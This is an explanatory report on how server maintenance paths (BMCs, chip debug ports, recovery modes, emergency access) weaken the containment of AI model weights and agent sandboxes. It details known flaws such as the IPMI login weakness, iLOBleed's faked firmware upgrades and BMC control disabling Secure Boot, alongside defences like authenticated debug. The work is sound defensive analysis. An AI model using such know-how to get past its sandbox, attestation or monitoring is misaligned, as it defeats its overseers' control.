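# Recovery modes, debug ports and maintenance access as weak points in AI containment

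## What maintenance paths are and why isolation depends on them

A maintenance path is any way into a computer system that exists for repair, testing, recovery or administration rather than ordinary use. Nearly every computer has several. A laptop has a recovery mode, a reduced way of starting up when its normal software fails. A processor has a debug port, through which engineers inspect and control its internal state. A server in a data centre has a second, much smaller computer on its motherboard that lets staff manage the server from another building. These paths conflict with isolation, the practice of keeping data and programs inside set boundaries. A repair path is useful only if it still works when the ordinary controls have broken down, so it can also let someone bypass those controls.

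Isolation of AI systems is usually called containment. It covers both keeping model weights from leaving the systems that hold them and keeping an AI agent's actions within set limits.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them has the model, and nobody can recall the copy once it is out. RAND, the US research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", partly because many of a model's safeguards are in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that an attacker who holds the weights could remove those safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The attacker would also avoid training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. Weights are easier to protect than research know-how in one way, because they are a digital artefact that a company can lock up in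 one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts could still have happened, since copying leaves the original in place and a victim may have reasons to keep quiet. The report describes possible thieves ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, roughly the range that RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) cover, and warns that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable of them.

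The other job is containing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by acting, for instance by writing and running code. An agent's code and commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose limits determine which files the agent can read, which networks it can reach and whose credentials it can use. A weight thief normally has to get into the protected system and then get the data out, whereas an agent starts inside with permission to run code, so the sandbox has to hold against whatever that code does. Both kinds of containment depend on the same machine, and a failure at a low level of that machine can undo both.

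### The layers of a server

Engineers describe a server as a stack of layers. The top layer is applications, such as the program that uses a model to answer users' requests, or the tools an agent calls. The operating system beneath them allocates memory, files and processor time, and controls what each program may access. Cloud data centres often run a hypervisor below that, which is software that lets one physical machine run several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The next layer is firmware, the software stored in devices that runs before, or beneath, the operating system. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely, even when the server's operating system is down. The silicon at the bottom executes everything else.

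A system's firmware is, in practice, many separate programs. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft that the US standards institute NIST finalised the following year, noted that one system may contain tens or even hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware. They run parts such as storage drives, network cards and graphics processors (GPUs), and much of their code is highly privileged. The stack also simplifies the position of the BMC, which sits beside the main processor and not strictly underneath it. The BMC belongs low in the order because it can change the firmware and settings that the main processor starts with.

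Whoever controls a lower layer can usually override the protections above it. Suppose the operating system lets only one account read the file that holds a model's weights. It can enforce that rule only while it is running. The hypervisor controls the memory that holds both the operating system's code and the opened file. The firmware ran before either of them and helped determine what started. The BMC can change the firmware's settings or switch the machine off. The upper layers may not detect a change below them, because any check they run relies on the layer that changed.

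The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned in joint guidance with the cybersecurity agency CISA that an attacker who controls a BMC can disable Secure Boot and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records how the machine started, and manipulate data on attached storage. Malware scanners and host monitoring are poorly placed to catch this. They run above the controller and may have little view of it, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026).

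That rule has exceptions, though. If a drive holds only encrypted data and the key is stored elsewhere, someone who controls the drive's firmware can read only scrambled bytes. Much of the defensive work in this field involves creating more such exceptions.

### Secure boot, roots of trust, attestation and confidential computing

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. In the version found on most servers, the firmware compares each piece of start-up software with a deny list and an allow list. According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware blocks software on the deny list and runs other software only if it is on the allow list. The firmware checks the bootloader, and the bootloader normally checks the core of the operating system. Firmware set to start the machine quickly may skip components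 that have not changed.

The root of trust is the hardware component whose correct behaviour all later security checks assume. No earlier check verifies it, so a fault in it passes undetected into everything that relies on it. NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, describes the whole physical platform in similar terms, as the first layer of any layered defence, which helps make the controls above it trustworthy.

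Secure boot acts locally and does not by itself prove anything to an outsider. That proof comes from attestation, a signed report from hardware stating what it is and what software and settings it is running. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work among an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which judges the evidence against a policy, and a relying party, which uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the machine. A bank's system might refuse to transact with a computer not known to be in a good state, and a store of encryption keys can likewise refuse to release the key to a set of model weights. But a report covers only what somebody chose to measure. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that Secure Boot is on because TPM attestation is in use, since attestation can work without any data about Secure Boot.

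Confidential computing means running a workload in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator should be unable to read. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on weights in usable form, which leaves them exposed in memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines the technique as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment", meaning an isolated part of the machine that can prove what it is. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes the aim as reducing or removing a cloud operator's access to code and data during execution. Lower layers of a system can normally read and control what runs above them, and confidential computing tries to change that. The hypervisor still gives the workload processor time but should not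 be able to read its code or data. The protection still depends on trusting the silicon and its firmware, so a maintenance path at that level matters more than it did before.

### Four kinds of maintenance path

Debug access exists because chips fail in ways that software running on them cannot report. An engineer working on a new processor, or on one that a customer has returned, may need to halt it and read its internal state before it can run any program. Factories use similar connections to test parts. A manufacturer that left these connections out would avoid a security problem but lose its best way to find out why a batch of chips did not work. Debug access does not always require a physical connector. For example, NVIDIA (2026) documents a debug mode in the start-up firmware of its BlueField network cards.

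The BMC handles most remote management. Its traffic should travel on a management network that is, in principle, separate from the network that carries workloads. Operators use a BMC partly to avoid sending a technician to restart each of several thousand servers. It is also the only component that still works in some failures. For example, NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, has twelve power supplies and needs three of them to start. With fewer than three, only the BMC is available (NVIDIA, 2025).

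Recovery paths bring a machine back when its normal software will not start. They may use a reserve copy of the firmware or a small rescue system on a separate disk. Regenscheid explains that without them, a successful attack on firmware could leave a system unusable, perhaps permanently or until the original manufacturer reprograms it. His guidelines therefore treat recovery as a security principle alongside protection and detection. A recovery path is delicate because it runs without the usual software and any protections that software supplied.

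Administrator override changes what a person may do and needs no special hardware. Its best-known form is emergency access, often called break-glass access, which gives staff exceptional rights when an organisation's normal controls fail. The network company Cloudflare learned that it needed better emergency access in November and December 2025, when two faulty configuration changes disrupted its service, the first for about two hours and ten minutes and the second for about 25 minutes. In both cases, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Only a handful of people could use its emergency paths at the time, and those paths opened few tools. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built backup authorisation paths for 18 key services and had run a drill with more than 200 staff.

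That is a good way to handle an outage, but it would be a harder choice for a company guarding model weights, because each person or service added to the emergency list is another that a thief could impersonate. Removing everyone from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because staff locked out in a crisis tend to improvise ways in that nobody has reviewed.

### Three questions to ask of every path

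Operators need maintenance paths, so the useful work is comparing and limiting them. That mostly means asking who can open each path, what it can reach while open, and what it leaves behind once closed.

Besides staff, the people and programs that can use a maintenance path may include anyone standing at the machine, anyone who holds a certain password or cryptographic key, the manufacturer, and software already running on the server. That software is easy to overlook. NVIDIA describes an optional internal link between the DGX B300's operating system and its BMC, which lets management requests travel without leaving the server. A user still needs an account with the right privileges, but where agents run code on a machine, a defender should know whether such a link is on and which programs hold the credentials for it.

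How to judge a maintenance path's reach depends on what is being protected. For model weights, it matters whether the path gives access to the decryption keys, or to memory or storage that holds the weights unencrypted. For an agent, it matters whether the path gives access to whatever enforces the sandbox. A closed session should leave a log, but it may also leave changed settings, a new account, different firmware or a diagnostic file containing a copy of memory.

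Established practice covers part of this. CSF Tools' *MA-4* reproduces the entry on remote maintenance from the US government's catalogue of security controls. The entry requires organisations to approve and monitor the activity, allow only the tools that policy permits, use strong authentication, keep records, and end the session and its network connections when the work is done. These five requirements control access well, but none calls for a check that the machine is in the correct state after the technician has left.

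### The maintenance paths of a GPU server

The DGX B300 is a fair example because NVIDIA publishes its manual and other makers build similar machines. For instance, customers setting up one of Cisco's servers for NVIDIA software begin by signing in to the BMC and checking the remote console. Most of the table below comes from the DGX B300 manual and NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. The last two rows draw on NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField and its description of Mission Control, its software for running whole clusters. Where the manuals don't name a user, the table lists the staff who would normally hold the role.

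| Maintenance path | Purpose | Authorised user | Reach while open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC web page and programming interface | Monitor health, control power, change settings | Administrators with a BMC account | Power, firmware settings, start-up order, BMC accounts and logs |
| Remote console | Operate the server as if at its own keyboard and screen | Administrators with a BMC account | Whatever the console shows, from firmware setup to the operating system's login |
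| Virtual media | Install or reinstall software without visiting the machine | Administrators with a BMC account | The software the server starts from |
| Local console | Work on the server when the network is unavailable | Technicians in the data centre | The same as the remote console |
| Firmware setup screen | Change start-up order, BMC network settings and TPM settings | Administrators at the local or remote console | Settings that apply before the operating system starts |
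| Rescue start-up | Repair a broken installation or erase drives securely | Administrators with the installation image | The drives, from outside the installed operating system |
| Firmware update | Install fixes and new features | Administrators, using images that pass a signature check | Code that runs beneath the operating system |
| Backup, restore and factory reset of the BMC | Return the controller to a known state | Administrators with a BMC account | The controller's own configuration |
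| On-site service | Install the server and set it up for the first time | NVIDIA field engineers or partner staff | The hardware, and the first administrator accounts |
| Management functions of the BlueField network card | Manage and repair the card separately from the server | Network or platform administrators | The card's firmware, console and logs |
| Cluster recovery software | Test and repair hardware across racks | Cluster operators with portal credentials | One rack or many at once |

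The table lists eleven paths, but far fewer credentials protect them. A BMC account opens several of the paths directly and also reaches the firmware setup screen through the remote console. It is better for an audit to count credentials and record which paths each one opens, because counting paths would make the server look more divided than it is. Access also broadens at higher levels of management. The cluster software in the last row can act on many machines at once, so its portal deserves at least as much protection as the most sensitive server behind it.

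NVIDIA's recommendations mostly concern who can access the BMC. It advises customers to put the BMC's port on a dedicated management network behind a firewall, and to use a method isolated from the internet, such as a virtual private network, for any outside access. In its deployment guide for clusters of the earlier DGX B200, the BMCs also connect through a separate "out-of-band" network.

The lasting effects of maintenance depend more on the job than on the path used to do it. A remote console session spent reading error messages may leave only a log entry. A firmware update installs code that will run at every later start, and restoring a backup brings back whatever configuration the backup held. The signature check on the DGX B300 blocks unsigned firmware and establishes that an image is genuine, but the operator still has to record which version was installed, when, and who authorized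 it.

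## Chip debug ports: from open test access in 1990 to authenticated debug

Individual chips have their own maintenance paths, at a lower level than a server's management screens show. The best known is the JTAG port, which engineers invented to find bad solder joints.

Until the mid-1980s, manufacturers often tested an assembled circuit board by pressing a bed of metal probes against it and measuring the connections between chips. As chips became smaller and more complex, their pins became too closely spaced for the probes, and some connections were hidden under the chips or between the layers of the board. Several European and North American companies formed the Joint Test Action Group (JTAG) in 1985 to solve this problem, according to *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1994).

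Their solution built the probes into the chips. Each input and output gets a small test cell, and the cells link into a chain. A tester feeds a pattern into one end of the chain, the chips pass it to each other across the board, and the tester reads the result at the other end. A wrong value points to a broken or shorted connection. The tester needs only four signals, however many pins the chip has. One user reported separating assembly faults from design faults in two days instead of six weeks.

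In 1990 the IEEE, an engineering standards body, adopted the design as standard 1149.1, for the "test, maintenance, and support" of assembled boards (IEEE, 1990). The standard also let chip makers put other functions behind the same port. By 1994 these included self-tests and tools for debugging a processor from the inside. Van den Eijnden's *The Long-term Shaping of the JTAG/Boundary-scan Standards* describes how engineers came to use the port for programming chips as well.

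Fern and Cheng (2018), in *Pre-silicon Formal Verification of JTAG Instruction Opcodes for Security*, write that JTAG at first offered no security measure except obscurity. That was reasonable in a factory, where the manufacturer's own employees handled the board, but much less so once a customer or a thief had it. Fern and Cheng list cases in which outsiders used undocumented JTAG functions to run unsigned software on Microsoft's Xbox 360 console and to inspect the memory of working devices.

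Many engineers accepted the risk because they believed that anyone who can touch a machine has already beaten its security. Lambert (2016), in *Enterprise Platform Systems Management Security Threats and Mitigation Techniques*, partly agrees when the attackers are as sophisticated as nation states, but argues that manufacturers can still stop casual and moderately skilled ones. Companies guarding model weights can't dismiss the threat from nation states, because they expect them to be among the thieves. More people may also handle a server than its owner realises, including workers at freight companies, installers and repair depot staff.

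### Test functions that survived into finished products

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. Actel launched it in 2005, and its buyers included military and aerospace companies. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported finding an undocumented function behind its JTAG port. A secret key protected the function, and they recovered the key by analysing signals the chip gave off while it worked. Someone with the key could read the customer's design, reprogram the chip or destroy it, even if the customer had locked the chip.

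The researchers called the function a backdoor, and some news stories and blogs blamed China. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denied that he or his co-author had ever done so. Microsemi, which by then owned Actel, replied on 31 May 2012 that it had designed no feature for bypassing the customer's security (Evertiq, *Microsemi refutes researcher claims*, 2012). In a longer reply in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company described an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said it disabled this facility in all shipped devices, and that nobody could enter it on a programmed chip unless the customer supplied a passcode.

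Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. That makes a planted backdoor unlikely, but it is still unclear how well the passcode protected customers, because the researchers maintained that their key worked on locked chips. A test function with a hidden key is equally useful to an attacker whether a spy or a test engineer added it.

No update could remove the function, because it was part of the silicon. Skorobogatov concluded that only a new chip design would solve the problem, and that owners of existing chips could at most make an attack slower and more expensive. Microchip, which has since acquired Microsemi, sells security-focused FPGAs that let customers disable debug features and permanently switch off factory test modes.

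In November 2021, Intel disclosed a flaw that its customers could patch (Intel, 2021). Someone with physical access to certain processors could activate test or debug logic while the machine was running, without authenticating, and might then gain higher privileges. The flaw, CVE-2021-0146, affected several Pentium, Celeron and Atom families, including some for embedded systems. Intel rated its severity high, at 7.1 out of 10. Intel's list of affected products did not include the Xeon processors that AI servers commonly use. Mark Ermolov and Dmitry Sklyarov of the security company Positive Technologies had reported the flaw with Maxim Goryachy, an independent researcher.

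Intel released firmware updates, but owners had to get them from their computer's manufacturer. The Linux distribution Debian explains in its entry for *CVE-2021-0146* that the processor needs the fix before it has fully started, so the processor updates packaged with an operating system load too late. A machine whose manufacturer had stopped issuing updates would have stayed vulnerable even if its owner updated everything else.

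### Lifecycle states

The simplest defence is to permanently disable the port by blowing a fuse when the chip leaves the factory. Fern and Cheng note that this prevents most attacks through JTAG but also prevents anyone from diagnosing a failure in the field. Researchers had long sought something less drastic. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Security and Testing*, counted 20 years of work on defences for test interfaces. *Secure JTAG Implementation Using Schnorr Protocol* proposed that the chip and the tester authenticate each other before the port opens.

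Two open-source designs now show how a full defence works. OpenTitan is a root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can build into larger chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* defines its scope as data-centre chips, including processors, GPUs and network cards, a scope that covers most of what an AI server contains.

Both designs give each chip a lifecycle state, which records whether the chip is in testing, in production or back for repair. The chip stores this state in one-time programmable memory. Hardware can add to that memory but can't restore an earlier value, so a chip never returns to a state it has left. The state determines which functions the hardware allows, and no software setting can override it. The table gives the main states from OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*. In the table, "direct storage access" means reading or writing the chip's storage in a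 way that bypasses the normal protections.

| State | Purpose | What the hardware allows |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Chip fresh from fabrication | Only a move to testing |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Running code, debug, factory tests, direct storage access |
| DEV | Software development | Running code and debug |
| PROD | Normal use | Running code |
| PROD_END | Normal use, with repair ruled out for good | Running code |
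| RMA | Fault analysis by the manufacturer | Running code, debug, factory tests, direct storage access |
| SCRAP | End of life | Reading the lifecycle state |

The test state can safely allow full access because the chip has nothing worth stealing yet. The hardware blocks certain root secrets from being stored until the chip has left testing. The factory also uses a TEST_LOCKED state, with the same restrictions as RAW, to protect chips in transit between sites.

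If damage or tampering leaves memory with values that match no legal state, OpenTitan treats the chip as invalid and allows nothing, not even running code. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* also specifies four bits for each signal that switches a function on or off, with one pattern for on and its exact opposite for off. Every other pattern is invalid, so a fault that flips one bit cannot turn "off" into "on".

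OpenTitan has no temporary debug mode for chips in production. Its designers worked out that such a mode would need a time limit, a limit on restarts, and a signed exchange that nobody could replay. They still rejected it, because someone using debug access could take control of the chip without its processor detecting this.

### Signed unlocking, one chip at a time

Caliptra's designers accepted that risk and tried to manage it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) reuses OpenTitan's lifecycle controller but adds a debug mode for production chips, so engineers can investigate a fault without retiring the chip. This helps considerably when the chip is an expensive GPU.

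Software can't open debug access unless someone sets a physical signal on the chip before Caliptra starts up. When the hardware detects the signal, it erases Caliptra's secrets before exposing any debug interface. The engineer then requests a debug level, and the chip replies with a challenge made up of its identifier and a new 384-bit random number. Whoever holds the private keys for that level signs the challenge and returns it with the matching public keys.

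The chip then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the public keys and compares it with the one stored for the requested level. If they match, it uses the keys to verify two signatures on (*d*, *n*). One uses conventional elliptic-curve cryptography and the other uses ML-DSA, a newer method intended to withstand quantum computers.

Including *d* prevents anyone from using the response on a different chip, and including *n* prevents anyone from recording it and reusing it later. Using public-key signatures may matter most, because the chip contains only a fingerprint of the public keys. An attacker who read everything on the chip would still have no private key to sign with. Skorobogatov and Woods were able to extract the secret that opened the ProASIC3's test function because that chip contained it.

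Caliptra supports eight debug levels by default, each with its own keys, so a company can give a technician limited access. The lowest level opens Caliptra and the small controller next to it. The designer of the surrounding chip decides what the other levels do, so the same level may expose very different things on two manufacturers' products. A buyer would need a list from each manufacturer of what each level opens.

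Buyers should also ask what gets erased when debug is enabled. Caliptra erases the secrets from which it derives the chip's identity, and it signals the surrounding chip beforehand so that the chip can clear its own secrets. On a GPU, those would include any model weights in memory. The GPU's designer has to build the circuit that acts on the signal.

### A production chip goes back for repair

Suppose an OpenTitan chip holds the key to an encrypted drive of model weights, and the chip starts to fail. The operator sends it back to the manufacturer. OpenTitan's documentation calls the manufacturer the silicon creator and the operator the silicon owner.

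| Stage | State | What the repairer can see | What the repairer cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip arrives | PROD | The lifecycle state and the chip's ordinary behaviour | The processor's internal state, the owner's stored data, the keys |
| The repairer enters the token for this chip | PROD | The same | The same |
| Hardware erases the owner's storage and confirms the erasure | PROD | The same | The owner's code and data, which no longer exist |
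| The chip enters the repair state | RMA | The processor's internal state, test results, whatever storage remains | The owner's code and data, and the keys the chip used in production |
| The repairer finishes | SCRAP | The lifecycle state | Everything else |

Each chip has a different token, so a repairer cannot use one chip's token to open another customer's chip. But the silicon creator controls the tokens, and OpenTitan's designers did not want owners to have to trust the creator completely. They therefore added the erasure and a second protection in how the chip produces its keys.

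An OpenTitan chip derives its working keys from stored secrets whenever it needs them. The hardware includes the chip's lifecycle state in the calculation, so moving the chip from production to repair produces completely different keys. The chip can then no longer decrypt anything the owner encrypted with the old keys. Copying the encrypted drive beforehand doesn't help the repairer, because the chip can't return to production and derive the old keys again. The key change also prevents a dishonest manufacturer from putting a chip into the repair state and using it to impersonate the owner.

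The drawback is that the manufacturer learns why the chip failed but does not really repair it, and the operator gets a different one. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* likewise has a chip in this state removed from the active fleet. The operator therefore needs another copy of the drive key somewhere safe, or it too will lose the weights on the drive. The hardware must confirm the erasure before it opens the chip, so a chip whose storage has failed may be impossible to examine.

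The PROD_END state is for operators who would give up fault analysis to avoid the risk. On OpenTitan, it permanently disables debug access. A chip in Caliptra's PROD_END state can't enter the repair state but still accepts signed debug requests. A customer who assumed the two were equivalent would be wrong about whether anyone could still debug the chip.

### NVIDIA's reset rule for GB200

Besides reading what the owner left on the chip, a repairer can leave something dangerous behind. NVIDIA's GB200 systems combine its Grace processors with its Blackwell GPUs in trays that slide into a rack, and engineers can open debug functions on a tray with a debug token. NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* requires operators to remove the token afterwards and then restore the permanent storage of the BMC, the processors, and a second management controller called the HMC to its factory state.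 The guide that contains this rule now also covers the newer GB300.

The rule implies that debug work can leave traces that survive a restart, since the reset would be pointless if removing the token undid everything that happened during the session. NVIDIA does not list what might remain, but likely candidates are the usual leftovers of maintenance, such as changed settings and diagnostic files.

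OpenTitan and Caliptra erase secrets before debug opens, which protects the previous user's data from the engineer, while NVIDIA calls for a reset after debug closes, to protect the next user from any changes the engineer made. A tray that handles model weights needs both. The hardware erases secrets automatically, but NVIDIA's reset depends on the operator. It takes six separate operations, two on each management controller and one on each of two processor modules, so a technician in a hurry could easily miss one.

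An operator can reduce that risk by having the cluster's scheduling software refuse a tray until it has a record of all six. It makes sense to copy the controllers' logs elsewhere first, since a factory reset may destroy the only account of what the engineer did. The rule covers only those three components, so the operator has to decide separately what to do about the tray's drives and network cards. Some hardware can help with checking. For example, the attestation report from NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card covers debug tokens applied since the last reset, according to the company's *ConnectX-9 Measurements*.

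### Keys, staff and older chips

Authenticated debug means guarding a few signing keys instead of every port. That is a good trade, but it makes the keys very valuable. Someone who stole a Caliptra debug key could sign requests for every chip that trusts it. The thief would still need a new challenge from each chip and somebody to set the physical signal, so the key alone would not let them unlock a data centre's chips remotely. The theft would be hard to recover from, though, because the fingerprints of the trusted keys are in fuses, which a manufacturer can't simply overwrite.

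A leaked OpenTitan repair token unlocks only one chip, and only after the hardware has erased the owner's data. But the manufacturer has to store, or be able to recreate, a token for every chip it may need to examine, and that collection is an obvious target.

The signing service also needs protection from ordinary misuse. In the process NVIDIA describes for its network devices, an engineer prepares a token request, a dedicated server signs it, and the engineer applies the signed token. NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* tool can prepare requests for all suitable devices on a machine in one batch. This saves time in a large cluster, but a signer who approves a batch without checking the list may open far more hardware than the fault requires. A limit on the number of tokens per request, with a second person's approval required to exceed it, would be easy to add.

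Some of the manufacturer's staff have legitimate access to tokens or keys, so they remain a risk even if nobody steals anything. OpenTitan limits what they could learn from a returned chip, but it doesn't protect the owner from losing the chip, because moving it to SCRAP permanently disables it and doesn't require the owner's consent. Caliptra makes this harder by requiring a physical signal to enter either SCRAP or the repair state.

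Fern and Cheng estimate that hundreds of engineers, along with many outside design tools, have access to a chip's design before fabrication. Any of them could add a debug function by accident or on purpose, and authentication can't protect a function that the security team doesn't know about. Fern and Cheng propose checking every possible JTAG instruction in the design mathematically. They tried this on OpenSPARC T2, a processor with 256 possible instruction codes, of which 86 had a defined use, and proved that all the undefined codes were harmless. They also found the extra functions in a modified version of the design, including several that gave access to the processor's cache. This is strong evidence that the check works, but it needs the chip's design files. An AI company buying finished GPUs would not normally have these, so it would have to ask the manufacturer to run the check.

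CHIPS Alliance treats attacks that open the chip's package as out of scope for Caliptra, and a capable state laboratory might well attempt one on a stolen chip.

Chips already in use are the hardest problem. The final version of Caliptra Subsystem 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance released in October 2025, includes erasure circuits, but an update can't add them to a chip that was made without them. A firmware update can sometimes fix a particular flaw, as Intel's did. Other flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chip, as with the ProASIC3 and often with flaws in the permanent start-up code that handles recovery. Operators of older hardware have to rely mostly on controlling physical access to it. If a failed part might still contain weights or the keys to them, destroying it may be safer than sending it back, even if that means giving up the warranty.

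## Server management controllers, 1998 to 2026

A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage a server remotely, whereas opening a chip's debug port usually takes someone at the machine. The BMC has its own processor, memory, operating system and network address. It runs on standby power, so it starts as soon as someone plugs the server in and keeps running after the server shuts down.

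In 1998 Intel, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and NEC published the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a standard that let one set of tools manage servers from different manufacturers. Version 2.0 added encryption and a new login method in 2004. Manufacturers sell their own versions of the management controller, such as iLO from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and iDRAC from Dell. Redfish, a standard the industry body DMTF introduced in 2015, does much the same job over encrypted web connections. Many servers support both standards, so a server bought with Redfish may still have IPMI.

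The IPMI specification allows a BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space", a phrase that appears in Schneier's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013). The 2023 guidance from the NSA and CISA lists tools that do not stop a compromised BMC. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, these include antivirus software, other tools that run above the controller, and TPM attestation. Many machines do not measure the BMC's firmware, so their attestation reports leave it out.

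### The login flaw of 2013

Dan Farmer contributed much to the public criticism of IPMI's security. His *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* collects his papers on the subject from 2013 and 2014. The best-known weakness, CVE-2013-4786, is in the IPMI 2.0 login. The user and the controller must each prove they know the password, and the controller goes first. It sends a value calculated from the password and numbers the user already has. An attacker can request this value without logging in and test password guesses against it on their own hardware. This guessing involves no failed logins, so locking accounts after repeated failures doesn't help.

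The standard requires this exchange, so a manufacturer can't patch it and stay compatible. The controller also can't store passwords as one-way hashes, as websites usually do, because the calculation needs the password itself. HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero and has studied these controllers since 2013, points out in *Lights Out* (2026) that every IPMI password can therefore be recovered from the controller's storage. Two other weaknesses from 2013 are optional features that owners can disable. One turns authentication off, and the other accepts a login with no username.

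In July 2013, a US government alert, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, warned that one password could give access to every computer in a managed group, and that few tools could detect a compromised BMC. It also said manufacturers had not clearly explained how to erase stored passwords without destroying the motherboard. It is still worth asking how to do this before selling or returning a server.

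Moore and Farmer also measured how many machines were exposed. Dark Reading reported that about 300,000 servers online were at serious risk. Moore had found at least one of six specific flaws in more than 100,000 of them. In November, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted over 35,000 exposed interfaces from the server maker Supermicro alone.

### Attacks on working servers

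By 2018 criminals were using these controllers to spread ransomware, according to Moore. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malicious firmware found in HPE iLO 4 controllers on real servers. It had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks did not remove it, because the controller keeps its firmware on a separate chip. When an administrator tried to upgrade that firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and stayed in place.

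For defenders, the fake upgrade is the most important detail, because it means that the firmware version a controller reports is weak evidence of what it is running. The victims of iLOBleed noticed that their disks were empty. Someone copying model weights would have good reason to leave the disks alone, so the lack of known cases of such theft is not very reassuring.

In a study first presented in 2023, NVIDIA's security researchers examined a BMC firmware package common in data-centre servers. They had no source code, but they found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits to judge how serious the flaws were. Their paper, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, reports that the 2013 login flaw was still present. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them, and lacked standard protections against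 memory errors. An attacker could reach one such error before logging in.

The test server had Secure Boot turned off, but the team confirmed that someone controlling the BMC could have turned it off anyway. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplied the firmware, produced fixes, and NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices in parallel so that its customers could act sooner. The 18 flaws come from a single package, so they don't show how many an average controller has. But NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate, since it sells servers that depend on BMCs, including the DGX H100.

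The next major case also involved AMI's MegaRAC firmware. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in the firmware's Redfish connection, which is meant for software on a server to reach that server's own controller. The firmware did not properly verify that requests came from the server, so a remote attacker could gain full administrator access without a password. AMI supplied a fix, which owners generally had to get from their server's manufacturer.

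In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, which required US federal agencies to patch it by a deadline. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* identifies the flaw as the first BMC vulnerability in that catalogue. Eclypsium sells firmware security and benefits from the attention, but CISA made the decision to list the flaw. Criminals had already attacked BMCs years before the listing.

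### The scans of 2026

In July 2026 the security company Lava reported that 36,872 controllers answered from the public internet and that 24,650 of them sent password-derived data before login (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). Lava judged that passwords could be recovered from about a third of the captured values using public lists of common passwords or predictable factory formats. At 2,340 addresses, a named account had a password from such a list.

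Lava also tested two controllers at a US company that rents out GPU servers and whose policy permits such tests. Both were on current Supermicro boards and still used passwords in the factory format. The researchers did not log in, and the company fixed the exposure after they reported it. Two machines are too few to show how common the problem is, but both were recent GPU hardware, so it isn't confined to forgotten servers.

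BTW Media explains the limits of these numbers. Lava counted internet addresses on 6 May, and one address may lead to several servers. An attacker who receives password-derived data from a controller can use it to test password guesses, but has not yet broken in. The scan did not measure how many controllers attackers had taken over.

In August, Moore presented runZero's research at the Black Hat security conference. His scan of remote-management equipment got responses from 126,151 public hosts, about 22% of which were decoys set up to attract attackers. Including decoys, 40,634 hosts responded to IPMI and 24,129 disclosed password-derived data. The latter figure is very close to Lava's, but the scans are not fully independent because both teams used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

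| Date | Source | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Dark Reading | Machines online with at least one of six flaws | Over 100,000 |
| November 2013 | Rapid7 | Exposed IPMI interfaces from Supermicro only | Over 35,000 |
| May 2026 | Lava, in Help Net Security | Public addresses answering IPMI | 36,872 |
| May 2026 | Lava, in Help Net Security | Those disclosing password-derived data | 24,650 |
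| August 2026 | Moore | BMCs of any kind on the public internet | 83,659 |
| August 2026 | Moore | Public hosts answering IPMI | 40,634 |
| August 2026 | Moore | Those disclosing password-derived data | 24,129 |

Rapid7's count of 35,000 and Lava's count of 36,872 thirteen years later can't be directly compared, because Rapid7 counted only one manufacturer's controllers. An academic census from 2013, which Moore cites, found about 100,000 exposed controllers across all manufacturers. Compared with the 2026 scans, that census suggests that public exposure of IPMI has fallen considerably, though the methods differ. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, nevertheless reports that Moore's work found the exposure getting worse. That may be true of the whole management layer, since Redfish is now reachable on about 85,000 public hosts, but the IPMI counts don't show it.

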